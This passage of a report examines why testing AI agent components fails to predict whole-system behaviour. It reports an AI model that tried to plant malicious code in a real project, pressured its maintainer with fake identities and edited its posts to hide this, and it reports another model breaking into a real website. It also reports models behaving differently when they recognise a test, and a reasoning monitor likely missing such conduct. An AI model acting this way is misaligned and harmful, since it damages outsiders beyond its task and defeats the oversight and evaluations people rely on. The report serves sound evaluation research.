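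All three changes were live for part of the period, but they affected different users at different times. The result looked like one general decline, which made the causes harder to find. This apparent general decline isn't evidence that the changes made one another worse.

### A model that attacked a real software project

In July 2026, AISI asked several models to solve hacking challenges on simulated company networks. It gave them access to the real internet so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

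In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Errors in some challenges made them seem impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

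Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later examined whether the model understood what it was doing. They cut off the record of the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and summarised everything up to that point using the scaffold's usual method. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Finally, they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

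With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, which stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Asking the model directly is a kind of component evaluation, since it tests the model's judgement separately from the task. Mythos 5 would have passed if given the fuller summaries. AISI asked these questions only after the incident, but the answers show how a pre-release test could give false reassurance. *Alignment Investigation* suggests that the model's safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

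Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked after similar summaries, even though they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

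| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
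| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% may have different causes. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack if a developer gave it better tools. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fake. Newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested, which could explain some of their lower scores.

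An end-to-end test with simulated outsiders would plausibly have revealed this behaviour before July, since the later test did, but it would not have shown how the public product behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the filters the company uses for general-release models such as Claude Fable 5 were off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation and lacks the filters built into Fable 5. AISI's setup may therefore have been closer to what invited customers use than to the public product, although AISI notes that the exact configurations it tested are not for sale.

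Anthropic found similar incidents in its own hacking tests, with a simpler cause. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one case in which the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude couldn't reach the invented company, so it broke into the real one. The instructions would have been harmless on a closed network, and different instructions might have prevented the break-in even with the connection open.

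Anthropic believes that its usual guardrails would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. That is plausible, because Claude used basic hacking techniques, but it is a prediction, since those guardrails were not in place at the time. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might not have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

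### Chatbots and the 2026 midterm elections

Testers can also struggle to establish which configuration they have measured. In October 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting arrangements in the US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Overall, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including about a third of Claude's, a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

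Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the website. The nonprofit responded that it got similar results on the website. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Publishing separate error rates for the same questions on the website and the developer interface would settle most of this dispute.

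In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but defended the method by pointing out that many other products use the interfaces. Both kinds of test matter, but voters who use a chatbot's website need results from tests of that website.

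Unlike in the other cases, the dispute here isn't about a pre-release test that the chatbots passed. A test of the finished products could plausibly have found many of the errors, but only if someone had repeated it close to the election. Voting arrangements change, so an answer that was right when a model was released may be wrong by October.

### How often such failures happen

These cases can't show how often a system fails even though its components pass their tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) in the AISI test. By contrast, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its own models' runs and found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems and nothing else as severe.

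Neither figure measures how often agents fail in ordinary use. AISI gave a very capable model a hard task, open internet access and no filters, which made this kind of failure much more likely. Most of Anthropic's records came from runs in which the agent had little or no opportunity to fail this way. Only 9.2 million of them showed enough signs of internet access for a closer check. Calculating a useful rate would require counting the runs in which an agent could have caused the harm. The search could also have missed some cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 records found only three of the four incidents because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access.

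Published cases are also a biased sample. Millions of people used ChatGPT's sycophantic update, so its behaviour was hard to miss, while a fault in one small company's payment agent might never become public. And companies rarely write post-mortems when every part passed its test and the product worked.

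## How to test the assembled system

If the developers of the bill-paying agent test the whole product, they still have to decide what they want to find out. They might ask whether this configuration is acceptable, whether one base model is better than another, or whether a model is safe in any scaffold. Each question needs different runs, and a test that answers one may be almost no help with the others.

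### Starting from the claim

To support the claim that a configuration is acceptable, testers need to run only that configuration, on many tasks like those it will handle. The claim covers both the model and the scaffold, so the result should include any effect the scaffold has on the model's behaviour. Acceptable means meeting a set standard, such as fewer than one bad payment in 1,000, so testers don't need to compare the configuration with other agents.

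If two models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffolds, a hard task or a poor scaffold will usually lower both models' scores without changing which one ranks higher. An interaction between model and scaffold can change the ranking, because one model may do unusually well in a particular scaffold. Testers comparing models therefore need several scaffolds, even if that means fewer tasks in each.

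The claim that a model is safe in any scaffold is much harder to support. Testing can't prove it, because somebody can always write another scaffold, and a single unsafe one would disprove it. A developer can make the claim testable by narrowing it, for example to scaffolds that pass on the whole request and send every payment through the same filter. Testers would then look for the worst scaffold within those limits rather than average their results, because an average could hide it, just as the average sycophancy score hid large and opposite changes in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

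### Signal and noise

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to work out which of these claims a set of scores can support. The method splits the variation in scores into its sources. In an exam, for example, marks differ partly because some pupils know more and partly because some get questions that happen to suit them.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agents. They count a difference as signal if it matters to the claim, and as noise if it doesn't matter but can still change the ranking. Then

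reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0.5 means as much noise as signal. The same source of variation can be signal for one claim and noise for another. The table lists the sources of variation for an agent, with sizes invented for a worked example.

| Source of variation | Symbol | Invented variance |
|---|---|---|
| Some models are better overall | M | 1.0 |
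| Some scaffolds are better overall | S | 0.5 |
| Some models suit some scaffolds | MS | 1.0 |
| Some models suit some tasks | MT | 1.0 |
| Some scaffolds suit some tasks | ST | 1.5 |
| Everything else | E | 3.3 |

Suppose every model attempts the same t tasks in each of s scaffolds. The reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

S doesn't appear, because a scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their order. For a ranking of model-scaffold pairs, which are what customers actually use, the reliability is

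(M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t)

The interaction between model and scaffold (MS) now counts as signal instead of noise. A model working unusually well in one scaffold is a distraction when comparing models, but it is a good reason to buy that pair.

With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the first formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.64, and the second gives 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.116), or 0.96. The next table compares this design with two others.

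| Design | Ranking of models | Ranking of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in 2 scaffolds | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited tasks in 2 scaffolds | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20 tasks in 5 scaffolds | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Adding tasks barely improves the ranking of models, because most of the noise comes from MS, which only more scaffolds can reduce. The first and last designs both use 100 runs per model. Spreading those runs over more scaffolds gives a better ranking of models but a slightly worse ranking of pairs, so the best way to use a fixed number of runs depends on whether the claim is about models or pairs.

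### What Hardy and colleagues found

The data cover 22 benchmarks and 30,859 runs. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and account for 29,923 of the runs, which use 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) The tasks include web browsing, programming and customer service.

On those nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for model-scaffold pairs and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore be excellent for choosing a product even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

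If the set of scaffolds stays the same, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 on only two of the nine benchmarks.

These estimates are rough, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and most have large gaps. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, which is very little evidence about whether scaffolds suit some models better than others. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models would match between two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

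All nine benchmarks measure what agents can accomplish, and safety results may follow a different pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models and scaffolds, and the models ranked similarly on safety whichever scaffold they used. A rough calculation from their unsafe rates, treating the cases as fixed, gives a reliability of about 0.94 for ranking the five models from a single scaffold. These models differed widely, which makes them easier to rank. The same test would rank five models with nearly equal unsafe rates much less reliably.

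A highly reliable test also doesn't make a product acceptable, because the test could rank 20 agents perfectly when all of them are dangerous. Claims about an acceptable failure rate depend on the numerical scores, which Hardy and colleagues found were substantially less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a configuration fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how high p could be before a clean result became very unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives

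(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 runs, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. They need 3,000 clean runs to say the same about 0.1%. For a company that pays 20,000 bills a year, even a rate just under 0.1% could mean nearly 20 bad payments.

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. To support a claim of "below 1%", testers would need about 470 runs with only one failure.

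The same arithmetic applies to scaffolds. If testers picked ten scaffolds at random and the model was safe in all of them, it could still be unsafe in up to 26% of similar scaffolds. Testers usually pick popular scaffolds or ones they already have, so even that figure may be too low.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Testers often reach 300 runs by taking 30 tasks and running each ten times. Suppose one kind of forged invoice always fools the agent, and 5% of its work involves such invoices. The chance that none of the 30 tasks contains one is

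0.95³⁰ = 0.21

All 300 runs would then succeed, and repeating them would reveal nothing new. With 300 different tasks, the chance of missing every such invoice is less than one in a million.

How much the repeats are worth depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. If there are n runs in total and m per task, they provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

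independent runs. This is the formula that turned Kohli's nine judges into 2.2 votes. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 107, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.8% instead of 1%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs.

Repeated runs still help find failures that happen only occasionally on a given task. If an agent mishandles one invoice in 5% of attempts, a single run has a 5% chance of showing the failure, and 20 runs have a 64% chance.

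Tasks can also be so similar that they act like repeats. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) expanded 80 handwritten tasks to 356 by having GPT-4o vary the people and circumstances. An agent that fails one version of a task may well fail the others, so the set probably contains fewer than 356 independent tests.

### Runs that never reach the danger

Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave seven models real tools, such as a web browser and a command line, inside a sealed environment. The share of runs that ended before anything dangerous could happen ranged from 34.8% for GPT-5 to 48.9% for DeepSeek-R1. For example, an agent might fail to log in to a website and never see the file it was supposed to handle safely.

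| Model | Tasks that reached the danger | Unsafe, of those tasks | Unsafe, of all 356 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 232 | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 182 | 62.8% | 32.1% |

Across all tasks, DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer than GPT-5, but only because it got stuck more often. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report the rates for tasks where the model reached the danger, which is better. But the two models reached it on different sets of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 may have gotten stuck on the harder ones.

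When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate should also be based only on the runs that reached the danger. If 356 runs produced no failures but only 182 reached the danger, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 1.6%, not the 0.8% obtained by counting all 356.

The method of scoring can matter as much as the number of runs. In this study, a program checked the final state of the files and websites, and a judge read the record of each run. For Claude Sonnet 4, both methods gave an unsafe rate of 49.06%, but they flagged different runs. In about 15% of tasks, the program found damage where the judge had called the run safe. For o3-mini, the judge's rate was 72.7% and the program's was 32.3%, because the judge counted unsafe attempts that failed, while the program counted only damage. A company that wants to know how much money it could lose needs the program's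 score, but one that is about to give its agent better tools should worry about the judge's score.

### Too many configurations

With four models, three scaffolds, three tool sets and two filters, the bill-paying agent has

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72

possible configurations. If the developers can afford 3,000 runs and divide them equally, each configuration gets about 42. Should all 3,000 go well, the average failure rate across the 72 is probably below 0.1%. But one of them could still fail in nearly 7% of runs, since that would add less than 0.1% to the average.

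In a fully crossed design, testers run every configuration on every task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) crossed 12 models with 1,072 scenarios and two sets of instructions, for 25,728 runs. One set told the agent it was trusted to work independently. The other told it to watch for safety risks and not to act outside normal operations. On average, judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe, and the warning lowered the rate for most types of risk. Every model ran the same scenarios under both sets of instructions, so differences in the scenarios can't explain the lower rates. But the study used a single test setup, so it can't show whether the warning would work as well in another scaffold.

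Developers who can't afford a full cross can run part of it.

| Design | Configurations | Runs with 300 tasks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 72 | 21,600 | Depth, since the same money would buy 72 times as many runs of one configuration |
| Every model in every scaffold, with one tool set and one filter | 12 | 3,600 | All information about the other tools and the other filter |
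| Every pair of parts together at least once | 12 | 3,600 | Most combinations of three or four parts |
| One change at a time from a starting configuration | 9 | 2,700 | All interactions |

Software testers call the third design pairwise testing. It needs at least 12 configurations because there are 12 ways to pair a model with a scaffold. If the tools and filters are chosen carefully, the same 12 configurations also cover every other pair, so they would include any two parts that always fail together. But the agent has 102 possible combinations of three parts, and 12 configurations can include at most 48 of them.

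Changing one part at a time takes few runs and is common, but it can produce badly wrong predictions. In Gringras's sycophancy test, applying the map-reduce effect measured only on Opus 4.6 to Llama 4 would have predicted an impossible score of −5.8%. Llama 4 actually scored 29.8%.

Partial designs don't matter much to a company that uses only one configuration. It should spend its whole testing budget on that configuration and test again when a supplier changes a part. Partial designs are more useful to developers whose customers choose their own parts. These developers could use one to look for problems across the range of configurations, then run the most popular configurations enough times to support a claim about each.

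### What large tests cost

Running all the agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost more than $47,000, according to Hardy and colleagues. If that covers all 29,923 runs, each run cost about $1.57. At that price, 3,000 runs of one configuration would cost about $4,700, and 3,000 runs of all 72 configurations would cost about $340,000. Long tasks on expensive models could cost far more.

Models can be ranked for less money by running a sample of tasks from each of several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues calculated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks rather than one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, roughly 83% less than the full set would cost. They also adjusted the models' results for differences in tasks and scaffolds, then compared the resulting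 ranking with four benchmarks they had left out. The average agreement was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.46 for a ranking based on a simple average of scores. Three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models.

This saving isn't available when the goal is to show that the failure rate is low. Even if the system passed all 126 tasks, 14 on each of nine benchmarks, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 2.4%.

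Developers can also save money by having a model write the tests. For each of 16 types of risk, Jia and colleagues had experts write seven scenarios, which GPT-5.4 expanded to 67. GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, played the user who pressed the agent to cut corners, and served as the main judge. A risk that GPT-5.4 tends to overlook could therefore be missing from both the scenarios and the verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts with three other judges and with people, which helps catch errors in the verdicts but doesn't fill gaps in the scenarios.

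### Artificial settings

In one of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, an agent handles building permits. A summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, but the original records show that it still needs a fire-safety check. After three messages from an impatient user, the agent finalises the permit. The failure is realistic, but the setting is less so, because the agent uses a simulated tool with an unlikely name, "apply_context_based_state_update", and each conversation ends after at most four turns.

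Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their tests more like ordinary work by using real software and private copies of real websites. Their agents could leak a document or delete a file without hurting anyone. The realism also gave the agents more ways to get stuck, which is partly why so many runs were uninformative.

Testing on live systems is more realistic still, but it can do real harm. AISI's hacking tests had internet access by default until Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. Anthropic reports that they no longer do. A payment agent could be tested more safely on copies of the company's real invoices, with a transfer tool that only records what it would have sent. Real invoices have odd formats and missing details that invented ones tend not to have. This test wouldn't show what happens after a payment, such as a supplier replying to complain about a wrong amount.

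### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. To support a claim that a harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million, testers would need three million runs without that harm, which would cost nearly $5 million at $1.60 each.

Testers can do much better if they know what makes the harm possible. The chance of paying a forged invoice is the chance that one arrives, times the chance that the agent pays it. Suppose the company's records show that one invoice in 10,000 is forged. Testers can give the whole agent 300 different forgeries, and if it refuses them all, its failure rate on forgeries is probably below 1%. The overall rate is then below

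1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

with 300 runs instead of three million. The result depends on the test forgeries being like the real ones, and criminals will change theirs if they stop working. It also covers only a danger that somebody thought of. AISI would have had to imagine an agent inventing several people to pressure a software maintainer before it could have tested for that.

Companies need to keep checking for failures after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, a form of stress test. Monitoring can find a failure that nobody predicted, but only after the agent has started to go wrong.

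### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Throwing out those runs isn't practical. If testers trusted only the other 4%, a set of 300 clean runs would shrink to 12, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 22%. The model might also have recognised the test in those 12 runs without mentioning it.

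A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it normally would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from its effect on behaviour and criticises Anthropic for publishing too little about the effect. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals as well as its output, and judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

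In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models at OpenAI handled long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use.

The researchers then varied what they told the models about the test. Stating the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, with the correct purpose and a false one moving them in opposite directions, while saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would normally respect.

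Testers can't simply mark down every good score from a model that suspects a test. They can repeat some runs after telling the model their purpose, to see how much its guess affects the results, and compare test results with similar decisions in real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between test results and real use. A company with a new product has no real use to compare against, so it would have to release the product gradually and check whether its early behaviour matches the tests.

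In these tests, bad behaviour deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. When Mythos 5 attacked the software project, it had often reasoned that the real people it was targeting were part of the test.

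## How component tests can support a judgement about the whole

An end-to-end test might show that the bill-paying agent pays 85% of invoices correctly, but not which part to repair. Component tests can help locate that part, and they also cover conditions that rarely arise in ordinary runs. In Uchibeke's simulated bank, the models alone paid a forbidden recipient about once in every 550 runs. To see how a filter handles 300 such payments, testers could run the whole agent about 165,000 times, or write 300 transfer calls and send them straight to the filter.

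Component tests can also reveal faults earlier. A developer can test a supplier's new version of a component before adding it to the agent. Once the component is in the agent, a fault in it may have no visible effect for many steps, as the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

### Recording what happens at each stage

To find where a failure began, developers need a log of what each component received as well as what it decided. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the inputs help, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts had marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became inevitable. With complete logs, a language model named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54%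 and 17%.

A complete log lets developers report two rates for each stage, much as De Corte and colleagues reported two kinds of ratio for hiring. The stage rate is the share of correct inputs that the stage handles correctly. The cumulative rate is the share of all cases that are correct so far. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 legitimate invoices:

| Stage | Correct inputs received | Handled correctly (stage rate) | Wrong inputs corrected | Correct so far (cumulative rate) |
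|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the invoice | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | – | 800 (80%) |
| Model writes the transfer call | 800 | 780 (97.5%) | 170 of 200 | 950 (95%) |
| Filter allows the payment | 950 | 855 (90%) | 0 of 50 | 855 (85.5%) |

The filter is a better place to start than the search, provided that the developers can cut its false alarms without letting more harm through. The stage rates alone would lead them to repair the search. But the cumulative rate rises after the second stage, because the model usually detects a wrong date and searches again, and then drops when the filter blocks 95 good payments. If the other stage rates stayed the same, a perfect search would raise the total from 855 to about 878, while a filter with no false alarms would raise it to 950.

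### Replacing one part's output with a correct one

That calculation assumes that later parts would handle the extra correct inputs as well as they handle the current ones. Testers can check this by replacing one part's output with a correct one, running the rest of the system and seeing whether the final result improves.

Researchers had already replaced parts of vision systems with people to see how much each part's weaknesses mattered. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) developed this idea into a general method for deciding what to repair. They tried it on a system that captioned photographs. One part listed the objects and activities in the photograph, another wrote 500 possible captions from the list without seeing the photograph, and a third chose the best one. People hired online corrected the parts' outputs for 1,000 photographs and rated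 the resulting captions.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the list to matter most, but correcting the final choice helped more. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, far less than rebuilding a part to find out whether it was worth improving. Engineers would usually see smaller gains from improving a part, though, because they can rarely make it as accurate as the people who corrected its output.

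Improving one part can also make the final result worse. For one photograph, the first part wrongly listed a computer. When the computer was removed from the list, the caption-writing part treated a teddy bear wearing glasses as too unlikely and described a person instead. The new caption was less accurate than the original one, but a component evaluation would have recorded the corrected list as an improvement.

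The same method works for an agent's surroundings. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work.

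### Finding the step that caused a failure

Substitution takes many runs if nobody knows which of an agent's 50 steps to correct, so researchers have tried using language models to pick the step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The paper's best method found the step with this error in only 8.77% of failures from a hand-built system.

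Later methods do better at attributing failures. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) traced how each error spread through later steps before choosing one as the cause.

| Method | Failed runs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 58 from a hand-built system | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
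| Random guess | 126 from automatically built systems | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 220 from three systems | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, logs and reruns | 220 from three systems | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues' method also had the correct answer to each task, so their results aren't directly comparable with Liao and colleagues'. But in both studies, the methods were much better at identifying the failing component than the failing step. *VERSE* (2026) similarly reports that reading a log revealed the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

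These modest scores are hard to interpret because the labels are often doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 labelled failures and found the label uncertain in 14. Many of those runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. Scores can also be inflated by guessing from where the labelled step tends to fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as a gain over a guess based only on that position.

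Correcting a suspected step and rerunning the agent avoids the need for labels. Ma and colleagues edited the instructions at a suspected step and reran the agent from there. On general tasks, between 18% and 28% of the reruns succeeded, and on maths problems 49% did. Some of the successful reruns might have succeeded on a second try without the edit.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, corrected for the chance that a rerun succeeds by luck. They collected 62 failed runs on simulated office tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. A diagnosing model read each run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment before that step and let the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original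 action. Luck mattered a lot, since reruns from randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time with the original action.

The diagnoses still helped. Corrections from the 13 models raised the success rate by 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, with no statistically clear differences between models. In one run, the agent had sent an incomplete email. Most of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund.

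These experiments depend on restoring the agent's situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Runs restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it as well removed every difference. The final scores matched even before this fix, so comparing only the scores would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed sequence of actions with no language model, and it is unclear how much such differences affect real agents.

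### When two parts share the blame

Suppose the agent pays last month's bill twice because the search returned the wrong invoice and a duplicate check then missed it. Correcting either part would have prevented the second payment, so if testers correct each part separately, each appears 100% responsible, for a total of 200%. If they instead keep the first correction in place, correcting the other part makes no difference, and that part appears to bear no blame.

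*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame using the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages a part's effect over every order in which testers could correct the parts. If they correct the search first, the search gets all the credit for preventing the payment and the duplicate check gets none. If they correct the duplicate check first, it gets all the credit, so each part averages half. The number of combinations doubles with every extra step, so Shah estimates the average from a random sample of orders. In an artificial example with a known answer, two steps that jointly caused a failure received 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Shah has not validated the method on real agent failures.

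Correcting one part at a time also misleads when there are two faults and each is enough to ruin the payment. Correcting only one doesn't help, but correcting both does. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of corrections.

Benchmarks use different conventions to assign blame when components share it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* would attribute the failure to the search, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the duplicate check, because its job was to catch such mistakes. For a developer, it matters more which part is easier to repair and which repair would prevent more failures of other kinds.

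### Adding faults on purpose

Testers can also put an error into a run that was going well, which engineers call fault injection. To learn how the bill-paying agent handles a wrong invoice, they could replace the search result with last month's invoice in 200 runs and count how often the model writes a wrong transfer call. Serval used fault injection to show that a small model kept counting from a wrong number.

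Fault injection can also produce failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run. The dataset includes only errors that turned success into failure. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it excludes cases where the agent recovered, and developers need those cases to estimate how much harm a fault would do.

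Artificial faults may differ from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on the benchmarks it examined, simple predictors could match or beat GPT-4.1 using surface clues, without comparing one step with another. Results can also depend on where the tester puts the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning. Tests that add errors to tool results could therefore greatly overstate how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

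### Arguing from parts under stated conditions

Tests estimate how often a part works, but for some properties engineers can prove that the assembled system will behave correctly. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract which states that if the input meets a condition A, the output will have a property G. The contract promises nothing about other inputs. To join two parts, engineers must show that the guarantee of the first implies the condition of the second:

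G₁ ⇒ A₂

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep refunds within an authorised limit, provided a policy service supplies valid information about that limit.

For the bill-paying agent, suppose the claim is that no payment ever goes to an account outside the approved list. Three contracts are enough to prove it:

- **Filter:** if it receives a complete transfer call, it allows the call only if the account is on the list.
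- **Scaffold:** it sends every transfer call to the filter in full, and passes allowed calls to the transfer tool unchanged.
- **Transfer tool:** if it receives a valid call, it sends money only to the account in that call.

This argument holds whatever the model writes, because none of the contracts requires anything of the model. Programmers can check all three contracts in ordinary code. The scaffold must not change the call, since otherwise the filter could approve one account and the tool could pay another. *CONTINUITY* (2026) includes this requirement among its conditions for combining an agent's security controls. Another condition is that an earlier part or the system's trusted starting point must establish every guarantee that a later part needs.

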